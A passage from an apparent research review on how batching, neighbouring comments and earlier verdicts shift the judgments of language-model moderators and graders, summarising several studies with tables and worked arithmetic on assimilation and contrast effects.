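| Both from another batch | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Earlier verdicts one level lower | 25 | 38 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
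| Earlier verdicts one level higher | 12 | 5 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| All earlier verdicts set to 0 | 62 | 69 | 25 | 32 | 53 |
| All earlier verdicts set to 4 | 28 | 19 | 54 | 50 | 40 |
| All set to 0 and neighbours' texts removed | 13 | 10 | 36 | 24 | 16 |

The texts and the earlier verdicts affect the target to a similar degree. The first two rows probably overstate both effects, because they pair comments with ratings that belong to other comments. Swapping both keeps the texts and ratings consistent with each other. It never changed more decisions than swapping either one alone, and usually changed fewer.

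In an earlier study of Chinese comments, Xie and Alanwar found a similar effect in a closed model that rates each comment separately with the other comments in view. The model does not write its verdicts in one continuous answer, so the wording of neighbouring comments can evidently change a verdict even when the model cannot see its earlier verdicts. Putting 16 comments in one request changed 9.2% of decisions on one test set and 10.7% on another, while repeating the same request changed fewer than 2%.

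The published table shows how many decisions changed but not in which direction, though part of this follows from the flag rates. Qwen3-4B flags about 60% of comments in batches, and setting all the earlier verdicts to 0 changed 62% of its decisions. At most 40 points can be comments that became flagged, since only about 40% were unflagged to begin with, so at least 22 points must be comments that lost their flag. The small Gemma-4 flags 31% in batches, and setting the earlier verdicts to 4 changed 54% of its decisions, so at least 23 points must be comments that gained a flag. In both cases, these comments moved towards the earlier verdicts, which is assimilation. The flagged share among the 200 targets may differ from that of the full sample by a few points, but that is too little to reduce either minimum to zero.

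These two extreme edits produce answers that the models would never write themselves, and Xie and Alanwar do not base their conclusions on them. For changes of one level, arithmetic alone doesn't determine which direction has the larger effect, but the results fit the same pattern. Qwen3-8B, which flags most comments, changed far more decisions when the earlier verdicts were lowered than when they were raised. Granite, which flags fewer than half in batches, showed the opposite. But models that already write many zeros have fewer verdicts to lower, which could produce the same difference.

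The last row of the table makes it unlikely that the models were just repeating a digit. A column of zeros changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it appeared next to real comments, but only 13% when it appeared next to blanks. The ratings seem to have their full effect only when there are comments beside them. One plausible explanation is that the model treats its earlier ratings as examples of how strict to be. It could infer a very lenient standard from a 0 beside a slur, but nothing about the standard from a 0 beside a blank.

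In a hostile batch, high earlier ratings would probably push the next rating up. It is unclear whether the wording of the hostile comments would do the same. In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, the facts of past cases and the decisions recorded for them had opposite effects. If the same is true of comments and their ratings, the two influences would partly cancel, and the next rating would move in the direction of the stronger one.

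### Do batches make a moderator more lenient?

Several models flagged far fewer comments in batches than alone. The share flagged fell from 49% to 31% for the small Gemma-4 and from 59% to 43% for Granite. Among the larger models, it fell from 66% to 49% for GLM-4-32B, from 64% to 50% for Qwen3-32B and from 54% to 45% for Gemma-4-31B. The other models hardly changed. GLM-4-9B stayed at 48%, Qwen3-14B went from 62% to 61%, and Qwen3-4B rose from 58% to 60%.

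The shift can affect some groups more than others. In an earlier sample of 2,000 comments, the small Gemma-4 flagged 58% of comments about people's race when it rated them alone and 35% when it rated them in batches, while GLM-4-9B's rate rose from 49% to 55%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a website could change how well it protects a group just by changing how it batches comments.

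Xie and Alanwar looked at items on which the majority of fifteen batches disagreed with the verdict on the item alone. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label more often than the verdict on the item alone did. A more lenient verdict therefore isn't always worse, and judging a comment in a fresh context removes the influence of other comments without guaranteeing the right answer.

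The experiment can't show whether contrast caused the fall in flags, because it only compares comments rated in mixed batches with comments rated alone. Roughly half of each batch was harmful by the models' own standards, so ordinary insults could have seemed mild by comparison. But the models may also have become more lenient because they had to rate many comments at once, in which case 24 harmless comments in the same batch would have had the same effect.

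The tendency to flag less in batches is older than this study. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities*, used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 to label posts from a forum for "involuntary celibates", a community known for violent misogyny. They compared its labels with those of two human annotators on about 3,000 posts, using batches of 10 to 200. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, gives the percentage of posts with each label:

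| Posts in the batch | Non-violent | Explicitly violent | Implicitly violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| 20 | 62 | 26 | 12 |
| 50 | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| 100 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| 200 | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Average of the human annotators | 70 | 22 | 7 |

Going by the annotators' labels, a batch of 10 contained about three violent posts on average and a batch of 200 about sixty. If violent posts made nearby posts look more violent and the effect built up, the model should have labelled a larger share of posts violent in larger batches, but it labelled a smaller share. Labels for implicit violence, such as sarcasm and coded threats, almost disappeared. This is evidence against strong cumulative assimilation in that model. It is not clear evidence of contrast, because larger batches also gave the model more to read and more labels to write. The model labelled later posts in a batch violent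 slightly less often, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The forum study also shows that agreement with human labels can hide a shift in one direction. GPT-4's agreement with one annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.58 with batches of 10 and 0.62 with batches of 100. Yet the share of posts labeled violent fell from 42% to 28%. Matter and colleagues tuned the batch size and chose 50, partly because it gave about the same proportions as the human annotators. Tuning batch size is reasonable for estimating how much of a forum is violent, but it is a poor way to make a moderator more lenient because it gives no control over which posts lose their label.

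Results from literature screening suggest that the mix of items in a batch may affect a model's judgments. Hida and colleagues tested five reviews. In the four where at most 17% of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered the share by 25 points for Llama and 11 points for GPT-5-mini. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may move towards including a middling proportion of each batch. A moderator that did this would flag less in a mostly hateful batch and more in a mostly harmless one, which would be a contrast effect. But the evidence for the downward shift comes from a single review, and the reviews also differed in their topics and selection criteria.

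In their earlier study, Xie and Alanwar deliberately placed 144 comments that were borderline for the closed model into batches of 16 with either harmless or harmful neighbours. They tested that model and the five smaller open ones. The neighbours changed decisions in every model except GLM-4-9B, whose probabilities moved but rarely crossed the threshold. Quoting the target comment again inside the question did not remove the effect. The paper mentions this experiment only briefly and does not report whether the harmful neighbours made the borderline comments look more or less harmful.

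## Sequences of accept and reject decisions in one prompt

When a grader works through a list, each verdict may affect the next. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (October 2026), Li and Ding estimated this effect for three commercial models that accepted or rejected research proposals. All three were less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another. A moderator with the same tendency would be less likely to flag a comment right after flagging another, which would be a contrast effect. But the proposals contained no hostility, and the tendency may not carry over to moderation.

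### How one verdict predicted the next

Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 proposals in 200 batches, for a total of 6,000 verdicts per model. Each batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the model gave its verdicts one after another. All three models received the same 200 orders. The preceding verdicts in each batch were the model's own, whereas Temkit had scripted the verdicts in most of the conversations described earlier.

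Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. The gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9) persisted throughout the batches.

Some of that gap could arise even if no verdict influenced another. Each proposal appears once per batch, so when Gemini has just accepted a strong proposal, the others are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points (1/29), though only if Gemini gave each proposal the same verdict every time. Differences between batches have the opposite effect, because if Gemini is lenient throughout one batch and strict throughout another, acceptances will tend to follow acceptances. Li and Ding therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates these influences together.

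### The model, term by term

Let $p$ be the probability that the grader accepts proposal $v$ at position $j$ of batch $t$. The model describes the log-odds of acceptance, which are 0 when $p$ is 50%, positive above that and negative below:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_v + \beta_1 Y_{j-1} + \beta_2 Y_{j-2} + \beta_3 Y_{j-3} + \gamma F_j + u_t$$

The term $\theta_v$ is the proposal's quality as this grader judges it, which may differ from its real merit. $Y_{j-1}$ is 1 if the grader accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it, so $\beta_1$ is the effect of a previous acceptance compared with a rejection. $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the corresponding effects for the verdicts two and three places back. $F_j$ is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for all others. The term $u_t$ is the grader's overall leniency or strictness in a batch, which is the same for all 30 verdicts and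 varies around zero from batch to batch.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the previous verdict ($\beta_1$) | −0.53 | negative | −1.06 |
| Older verdicts with a clear effect | none | three back | two and three back |
| First-position effect ($\gamma$) | −0.53, not clear | borderline | +1.88 |
| Variance of batch-wide strictness | 0.45 | 1.17 | 0.42 |
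| Proposals accepted | 69% | 68% | 57% |

A given shift in log-odds changes the chance of acceptance most when that chance is near 50%. Gemini's raw gap, between 73.0% (log-odds 0.99) and 66.6% (log-odds 0.69), is about 0.30. A downward shift of that size lowers a 50% chance of acceptance to about 42%, but a 95% chance only to about 93%. Borderline items would therefore change most even if earlier verdicts shifted every item's log-odds equally, which fits Temkit's finding that verdicts moved more when a model was uncertain.

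Gemini's fitted effect, 0.53, is larger than the raw gap, partly because the statistical model separates it from the tendency of acceptances to cluster in lenient batches. An effect of that size lowers a 50% chance of acceptance to 37%. Claude's estimated effect lowers a 50% chance to 26% and a 95% chance to 87%. If Claude had accepted the last three proposals instead of rejecting them, the combined effect would lower a 50% chance to 15%.

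The first proposal has no predecessor, so the model treats it as if it followed a rejection and then adds $\gamma$. Claude was far more likely to accept a proposal in this position. Li and Ding used the estimates for Claude to simulate batches of six equally good proposals. The simulated judge accepted the first 91% of the time, the second 42% and the third 54%, after which the rate settled near 51%. The second proposal's rate is low because of the negative dependence, since the first proposal was nearly always accepted. Such a grader treats identical items very differently depending on their position, and shuffling them only randomizes which item benefits.

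### The check on 100 new batches

Li and Ding then had the three graders judge the same proposals in 100 new random orders. They kept the earlier estimates fixed and simulated 500 sets of verdicts for these orders. From the simulations they derived a 95% range for how often each pair of verdicts, such as a rejection and then an acceptance, should occur one, two or three places apart. This gave twelve ranges per grader, and the observed frequency fell within 34 of the 36.

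Both misses were for GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted proposals two and three places after a rejection slightly more often than predicted. The ranges were only 1.3 to 5.5 percentage points wide, so the predictions could easily have been wrong. Gemini's version of the model uses only the last verdict but still predicted all twelve frequencies, including those for verdicts two and three places apart.

The 36 predictions aren't independent, because the percentages for the four possible pairs at each distance must add up to 100%, so they provide less evidence than 36 separate tests would. The new batches also contained the same 30 proposals, so the check supports the equation as a description of how these graders handle these proposals in a new order. It doesn't test other proposals or tasks, and Li and Ding warn against assuming that the pattern holds elsewhere.

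### If "reject" meant "flag as harmful"

If Gemini's verdicts were a moderator's and each rejection were a flag, the moderator would have flagged 27.0% of comments that came right after a flagged one and 33.4% of those that came right after one it let through. The "genius" remark would be slightly more likely to stay up if the comment before it were a threat. Twenty threats in a row would have no more effect than one, because only the most recent of Gemini's earlier verdicts affects its next one.

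The study compares decisions that follow an acceptance with decisions that follow a rejection, and it has no fresh-context condition. The closest substitute is the first position, where the grader has not yet written a verdict. By Claude's estimates, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have an 87% chance in first position and a 26% chance after an acceptance. A moderator with these estimates would flag less after a flag than after a pass, but more in both cases than at the start of the batch. Flagged hostile comments would therefore seem to make it more lenient if the baseline is a pass, but stricter if the baseline is the start of the batch.

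The cause of the negative dependence is also uncertain. Accepted proposals are usually good, and the statistical model has no term for the quality of the preceding proposal. The next proposal may therefore look worse because the grader has just read a strong one, whether or not the grader accepted it. The refund experiments by Yao and colleagues make this plausible, because strong past cases lowered approvals even without recorded decisions. Li and Ding's data could help to separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the proposal's quality. Each proposal comes directly before another in about 193 of the 200 batches, and the grader will have accepted borderline proposals in some batches and rejected them in others. Comparing the decisions that came next in each case would hold the quality of the preceding proposal constant.

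Experiments that control the earlier verdict directly have not settled which way it shifts the next one. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, showed older models a student's profile with a decision to admit or reject, then asked them to judge a second student. The effect of the first decision had opposite signs in GPT-4o (0.11) and Llama 3 70B (−0.24) and was close to zero in GPT-4o-mini. Prompting GPT-4o to have an agreeable personality tripled the effect to 0.34, so the direction and size found for one model may also depend on how the prompt describes its role.

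There is some evidence that recorded decisions can make a newer model less likely to decide the same way. Yao and colleagues also used past cases that differed from the request only on the rule that made the request a close call. When these cases were marked "approve" instead of "deny", GPT-6.1 Sol approved 8 percentage points fewer requests. But four of the seven models in that study moved towards the recorded decisions, so the effect is not general.

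Xie and Alanwar produced assimilation by editing earlier harm ratings, which seems to contradict Li and Ding's result. The two findings are compatible if the edited ratings changed how strict a standard the model applied. A deserved acceptance gives little evidence of how strict the standard is, but the good proposal may still make the next one look weak by comparison.

A grader might also avoid long runs of the same verdict, as Xie and Alanwar note that people do, or accept a roughly fixed share of each batch. The second idea resembles Hida and colleagues' suggestion that batching moves a model towards including a middling proportion of studies. Li and Ding's results don't fit this idea very well. A grader with a fixed quota should respond to all its earlier acceptances, but Gemini responds only to the last one. Such a grader should also accept a similar number of proposals in every batch,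 but all three graders were noticeably stricter in some batches than in others. Hida and colleagues also gave their models the share of studies that was relevant. In batches, this information changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, though a model aiming for a certain share might be expected to use it.

Results from research proposals may not apply to comments. A grader may treat proposals as competing for limited funds and become stricter after accepting one, whereas a website can leave up any number of comments. The graders rejected only 31–43% of the proposals, so the experiment provides little evidence about long runs of rejections like the twenty threats. Most importantly, weak proposals aren't abusive, so the experiment would miss any effect of hostile tone on a moderator, such as making the whole page seem dangerous.

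### Strict and lenient batches

Differences in strictness between batches can look like assimilation. If a moderator flags 70% of comments in half of its batches and 30% in the other half, and no verdict influences the next, it will still flag 58% of the comments that follow a flag and only 42% of those that follow a pass. This happens because a comment that follows a flag probably belongs to a strict batch. Anyone who pooled the batches might conclude from the 16-point gap that each flag makes the next one more likely.

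Strictness varies widely between batches in Li and Ding's data. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in an average batch has about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and about a 25% chance in one that is one standard deviation stricter. For the other two graders, the chances are about 66% and 34%. Li and Ding computed their uncertainty by resampling whole batches, because the 30 verdicts in a batch share the same strictness and treating them as independent would make many results look more certain than they are.

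Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so differences in content can't explain why the grader was stricter in some batches. The order may matter, for example if the first few verdicts set a standard that the grader then keeps, or the strictness may come from randomness in the model's output. Real moderation batches also differ in content. If a batch full of threats made a moderator harsher towards everything in it, the effect would appear mainly in $u_t$, and $\beta_1$ could still be negative. The moderator would then flag more comments in hostile batches but, within each batch, be less likely to flag a comment straight after flagging another. This experiment can't show whether a batch's overall quality shifts the grader's standard, because every batch was equally strong.

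### Why averages can rank items but mislead about groups

A common remedy for order effects is to shuffle the items many times and average each item's verdicts. Li and Ding show that this works for finding the best item. Over many shuffles, each item appears about equally often in each position and in strict and lenient batches. A better item then has a higher average acceptance rate, even though the rate depends on the context.

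A small imbalance remains because every other proposal can follow the best one, but the best one cannot follow itself. Li and Ding's proof therefore requires a minimum gap between the top two items. With 30 items and Gemini's estimated dependence, a gap of about 2.3 percentage points in acceptance rate is enough.

Comparing two groups of items is harder, because equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in percentage points. Suppose a moderator flags one comment in group A 50% of the time and the other 98% of the time, and flags each of the two comments in group B 88% of the time. The log-odds are about 0 and 4 in group A and about 2 and 2 in group B, so both groups have about the same average. But the average flag rate is 74% for A and 88% for B. Using more shuffles would give a more precise estimate of this 14-point difference but would not shrink it.

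Li and Ding simulated the problem with two groups of 15 items that had the same average quality but very different spreads. Simple averaging favoured the more varied group in 83% of simulations with 30 batches and in 98% with 150. Over the same range, the share of simulations with a statistically significant false difference rose from 18% to 55%. When they fitted the sequential model and used its standard test, that share stayed near the intended 5%. When the groups had equal spreads and one was better, both methods nearly always identified it. Balanced orderings, which give each item every position equally often, did not remove the bias.

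The bias comes from the curve that links log-odds to percentages, so it would occur even without spillover, when a moderator judges each comment in a fresh context. The average flag rate is the right measure if a website wants to know what share of comments its moderator hides in each group, but it is misleading as a measure of the comments' average harmfulness.

The same curve can distort comparisons of spillover between groups of comments. Borderline comments would seem far more sensitive to context than clear violations, even if earlier material shifted the log-odds of every comment equally.

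Li and Ding also tried both methods on real judgments. Two statistical techniques had each produced a list of related terms from statistics papers, and the three graders marked 15 distinctive pairs from each list as meaningful or not, in 160 shuffled batches. An earlier human assessment had favoured one technique. With GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, simple averaging and the sequential model both favoured the same technique as the human assessment. With Claude, the sequential model did too, but averaging showed no clear difference. With Gemini, averaging favoured the other technique with high statistical confidence, and the sequential model showed no clear difference.

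This example is weaker evidence than the simulations. Li was first author of the 2020 paper that introduced the favoured technique, and the human assessment comes from that same paper. Gemini also gave 60% of the pairs the same verdict in every batch, and such verdicts don't determine a finite value of $\theta_v$. Li and Ding therefore had to assume how extreme the values could plausibly be, and the estimated difference between the groups depends partly on that assumption.

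## Earlier strong items and earlier scores shown to the grader

When a grader accepts a strong proposal and then rejects the next one, the rejection could be due to the earlier proposal's strength or to its acceptance. Experiments on these two influences seem to contradict each other. Models that had just read highly relevant documents gave later documents lower scores, which is contrast. Models that saw a low earlier score beside an answer also scored that answer lower, which looks like assimilation. A likely explanation is that strong examples change the scale on which a grader judges the target, whereas an earlier score gives it an answer to copy. A moderator that has just rated twenty threats has both the threats and their ratings in its prompt.

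### Relevant documents lower the scores of later ones

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested four models that are now several generations old. The models scored how well short passages answered a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the exact answer). For each of ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", the researchers drew four or eight target passages that human assessors had scored 2. They put the same targets into two batches, one opening with passages the assessors had scored 3 and the other with passages scored 0. They repeated this twenty times per query.

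On the flea query, GPT-4o gave the targets an average of 0.88 after four highly relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. The table shows this gap averaged over all ten queries. A positive number means the targets scored lower after the relevant passages.

| Model | 4 opening passages, 4 targets | 4 opening passages, 8 targets | 8 opening passages, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
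| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Chen and colleagues call this threshold priming, because strong early documents seem to raise the threshold that later ones must meet. The gaps for the two GPT models are large for a four-point scale.

Llama 2 70B is the exception. It showed the effect in the shortest batches but not with four opening passages and eight targets, and in the longest batches the average gap was slightly reversed (p = 0.049). Some queries in the longest batches had larger gaps, in both directions. Targets for a query about Legionella and pneumonia scored 2.33 after the relevant opening and 1.91 after the irrelevant one, while targets for a query about Medicare scored 1.75 and 2.14, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that high early scores may have anchored this model's later scores, but they didn't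 test this.

In the experiment, the models never scored the targets alone or after average passages, so the relevant passages may have lowered the scores, the irrelevant ones may have raised them, or both. Only the first effect would suggest that threats make a moderator more lenient than in a fresh context.

A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) provides limited evidence about newer models. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 again, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, to see whether prompting a model to adopt a personality would reduce threshold priming. They compared ten personalities with the default prompt in eight setups, which varied the batch length and the relevance of the targets. A highly agreeable personality narrowed the gap in all eight setups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. High openness narrowed it in all eight setups for Llama 3 70B, seven for Llama 3 8B and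 two for GPT-3.5.

These counts are weak evidence for a remedy. A personality with no effect would still show a smaller gap than the default in about half of the setups by chance, and the paper doesn't report how much the gaps shrank. It also measures the gap as an absolute value, so the results don't show whether the Llama 3 models scored the targets lower or higher after relevant passages.

### A low earlier score lowers the next one

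Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, kept each text the same and changed only the information about its history. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, which GPT-5.2 had written to be competent but not exceptional.

In the first of three conditions, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. The previous score therefore contained no information about the text's quality, but the grader could not detect this. The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations, 100 for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature (four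 settings), and 185,271 produced a valid score.

The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's $d$ is the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Change in score | Cohen's $d$ | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
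| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

For all eight models except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, though the effect on Llama 3.3 70B is too small to matter much. How much this harms decisions depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. Llama 3.2 3B has the largest $d$, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3 points, while Claude's fell by 22.

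It is less clear that the graders copied the number. Every previous score was below the acceptance threshold, so a lower new score could be a move towards the old one or a reaction to learning that an earlier judge had rejected the text. If the graders were copying, a previous score of 1 should lower the result more than a previous score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 on two texts. On a piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision and 4.36 when it included a previous score. Whether that previous score was 1 or 3.9 made almost no difference. But on a summary, each extra point in the previous score raised the new one by 0.27.

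Their test with category labels is better evidence of copying and closer to moderation. GPT-4.1 classified messages from marketing campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. For 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, while agreement with the chosen wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The two changes are almost equal, so increased agreement with the label shown accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. A general suspicion of revised or rejected work wouldn't explain why the model chose that label over the other wrong one.

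Prompting did not reliably reduce the effect. A warning to disregard earlier scores barely changed the drop on the summary (−0.46, compared with −0.43 without the warning), and asking for step-by-step analysis made it larger (−0.63). In the labelling task, the same warning removed the average loss of accuracy. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of numerical hints in questions, found that no remedy eliminated anchoring but reasoning reduced it most. The benefit of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the task.

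### Changing the scale and copying an answer

The previous score in this experiment was for the same text the model was judging, so the model could have used it as its answer. The opening passages in the relevance experiment were different items and did not include a score for the target. But they showed what a very good or very bad passage looks like, and a passage that merits a 2 looks less impressive after several 3s.

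*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) provides other evidence that context changes how models use a rating scale. Models rated how happy or unhappy they would feel about gaining or losing various sums of money. When each sum had its own prompt, the ratings changed steeply for small sums and then levelled off. When all the sums appeared in one prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. Showing a model its own earlier ratings had an intermediate effect on average. These results show that the same outcome can receive a different rating depending on what else the model has to rate, though they don't show contrast.

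A simple formula shows what the two influences would do to a moderator. Let $h$ be the harm score of a comment judged alone, $\bar h$ the average harm of the earlier comments, $h_0$ the average harm of ordinary comments and $\bar y$ the average score written beside the earlier comments. The new score is then

$$r = h - a(\bar h - h_0) + b(\bar y - h)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the change in scale and $b$ is the strength of copying. When no scores are attached, the last term drops out.

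Suppose the "genius" remark scores 4 alone, ordinary comments also average 4, and the twenty threats average 9. With $a = 0.2$, reading the threats without scores lowers the remark's score to 3. The first prediction is that abusive text alone should make later comments look milder. If each threat also has a 9 beside it and $b = 0.4$, the remark's score rises to 5 and the website hides it. The second prediction is that abusive text with high harm scores attached can make later comments look more harmful. This holds only if copying is stronger than the change in scale. With $b = 0.1$, for example, the remark scores only 3.5.

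The weights are invented, and no experiment described here measured both influences on harm ratings, so applying the explanation to abuse is conjecture.

### Evidence for the first prediction

The cleanest test is the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which past cases could appear without any decision. Unlike the relevance experiment, it also has a no-case baseline, a database lookup that returned nothing. Compared with that baseline, strong cases (those that deserved approval) lowered approvals in all six Claude and GPT models when the cases differed from the request only on the rule that made the request a close call. Weak cases raised approvals in five of the six models, with at least one of the two sets of cases. So strong examples can lower a judgment, and the contrast doesn't come only from weak examples raising it.

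Besides a change of scale, Yao and colleagues also propose an explanation they call discriminative inference, in which the model learns from strong cases what the target lacks. For example, a guest whose hot water runs out after ten minutes has a weaker claim once the model has read about guests with no water at all. In the relevance experiment, a passage containing the exact answer could likewise have drawn attention to what the later passages left out.

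The two explanations predict different effects in moderation. If threats change the scale, a mild threat should also look milder after twenty severe ones. If they draw attention to what is missing, the effect should be concentrated on comments that contain no threat, such as the "genius" remark. The refund data don't distinguish between the explanations, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed the same contrast of about 25 points whether human annotators thought the request deserved approval or denial.

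### Evidence for the second prediction

The relevance experiment counts against a simple version of the second prediction. The models wrote all their scores for a batch in one answer, so they had already written scores for the opening passages when they reached the targets. Those scores were presumably high after a relevant opening, yet the targets scored lower. Li and Ding found an effect in the same direction when graders could see their own earlier acceptances. Graders evidently don't copy a high score just because they can see one beside another item.

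In the refund experiment, the two influences nearly cancelled out for DeepSeek. It approved 40% of requests after three near-copies that were rightly approved, only 8 percentage points more than after three that were rightly denied.

Yao and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the other models, but adding each model's two effects gives a rough estimate. The first column of numbers below gives the effect of changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", and the second gives the effect of replacing weak cases with strong ones, with no decisions shown.

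| Model | Effect of decisions | Effect of facts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 | −22 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 | −27 | −16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | −19 | −23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 | −20 | +4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4 | −13 | −9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3 | −27 | −30 |

The sums assume that the facts have the same effect with or without a decision. For DeepSeek, the sum is +15 but the observed value is +8, so the small positive sums for Haiku and Luna may actually be zero or negative. The negative sums for the other four models are stronger evidence that a rightly approved case would probably make the next request look worse, even with the word "approve" beside it. In moderation, the equivalent would be a threat with a high harm score making the next comment look milder.

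The strongest evidence of copying comes from the compliance experiment, where the label belonged to the same message. Decisions on other requests had little or no effect on DeepSeek, so a moderator would probably copy little from unrelated threads.

Xie and Alanwar's results complicate this conclusion. When they made extreme edits to earlier harm ratings, many verdicts moved towards the edited ratings. But the edited ratings were often plainly wrong, so they may have changed how strict a standard the models applied. Xie and Alanwar also shuffled a model's own ratings among the neighbouring comments, which changed 5–19% of target decisions, depending on the model and task. Shuffling kept the average rating the same, so the models must have been responding to something else, such as which comment each rating belonged to or which ratings came last. If the match between comment and rating matters,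 mild comments with inflated scores would make a moderator harsher than threats with the high scores they deserve.

Temkit's results with histories of correct verdicts only partly support a change of scale. A change of scale could explain why models became more approving, by the study's formula, after mostly rejected items, but not why they also did so after mostly approved ones.

### A decision that moved the next one away

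One result, from He and Liu's admissions experiment, fits neither mechanism. The experiment used student profiles that Echterhoff and colleagues created for a 2024 study of cognitive bias in language models.

GPT-4o's decisions on the second student moved towards the decision on the first, as copying would predict, but Llama 3 70B admitted 46.0% of the second students after an admission and 70.3% after a rejection. A change of scale can't easily explain this, because the first profile was no stronger in one condition than in the other. He and Liu suggest that the model may be overcorrecting for bias, but they didn't test this. The model may also have acted as if the college had few places, so that admitting one student left less room for the next.

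GPT-6.1 Sol shifted slightly away from recorded refund decisions, which suggests that the Llama result isn't just a quirk of one older model. Limited places can't explain the refund result, since approving one refund doesn't prevent a company from approving another. Some models therefore seem to treat an earlier verdict as a reason to decide differently. With such a model, even a high harm score beside a threat could make the next comment look milder.

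## Hostile text in the prompt without a verdict attached

If strong examples shift a grader's scale, reading threats that come without harm scores should make later comments look milder. Two studies of harm detection seem to give conflicting evidence on this. In one, models flagged harmful sentences in a list more readily when more of the list was harmful, which looks like assimilation. In the other, models flagged toxic replies less often after a toxic comment than after a civil one, which looks like contrast.

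### Lists with more or fewer harmful sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave numbered lists of sentences to three small models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all now more than two years old) and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences in each list were unrelated, drawn at random from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The main lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list was harmful. Each setting had 128 random lists.

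They measured recall (the share of harmful sentences the model listed), precision (the share of listed sentences that were harmful) and predicted prevalence (the share of all sentences the model listed). All three rose as the share of harmful sentences increased.

Two of these increases would occur without any spillover. Suppose a grader finds 60% of harmful sentences and wrongly lists 10% of harmless ones, whatever surrounds them. If the number of harmful sentences in every 100 rises from 5 to 50, the grader's precision rises from 24% to 86%, and the share of sentences it lists rises from 12.5% to 35%.

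The increase in recall is better evidence, because recall doesn't automatically rise when a list contains more harmful sentences. The harmful sentences came from the same collections whatever their share of the list, so they were no more blatant on average in the more hostile lists, yet the models caught a larger proportion of them.

For innocent comments, it matters more whether the models also wrongly listed more of the harmless sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser observed that the models became worse at recognising harmless sentences as the harmful share rose from 25% to 50%. They don't report a false-alarm rate, but their other results imply that it rose. Predicted prevalence stayed fairly close to the true harmful share. If Llama lists exactly 5 sentences out of 100 when 5 are harmful, it can wrongly list at most 5 of the 95 harmless ones, or about 5%. If it lists exactly 50 when 50 are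 harmful, it wrongly lists one harmless sentence for every harmful one it misses. Llama caught 92% of hateful sentences when it judged them one at a time and a smaller share in lists, so it would have wrongly listed more than 8% of the harmless ones. The real increase was probably larger, because both limits assume the recall that makes it smallest. This estimate is rough, because predicted prevalence only approximately matched the true share.

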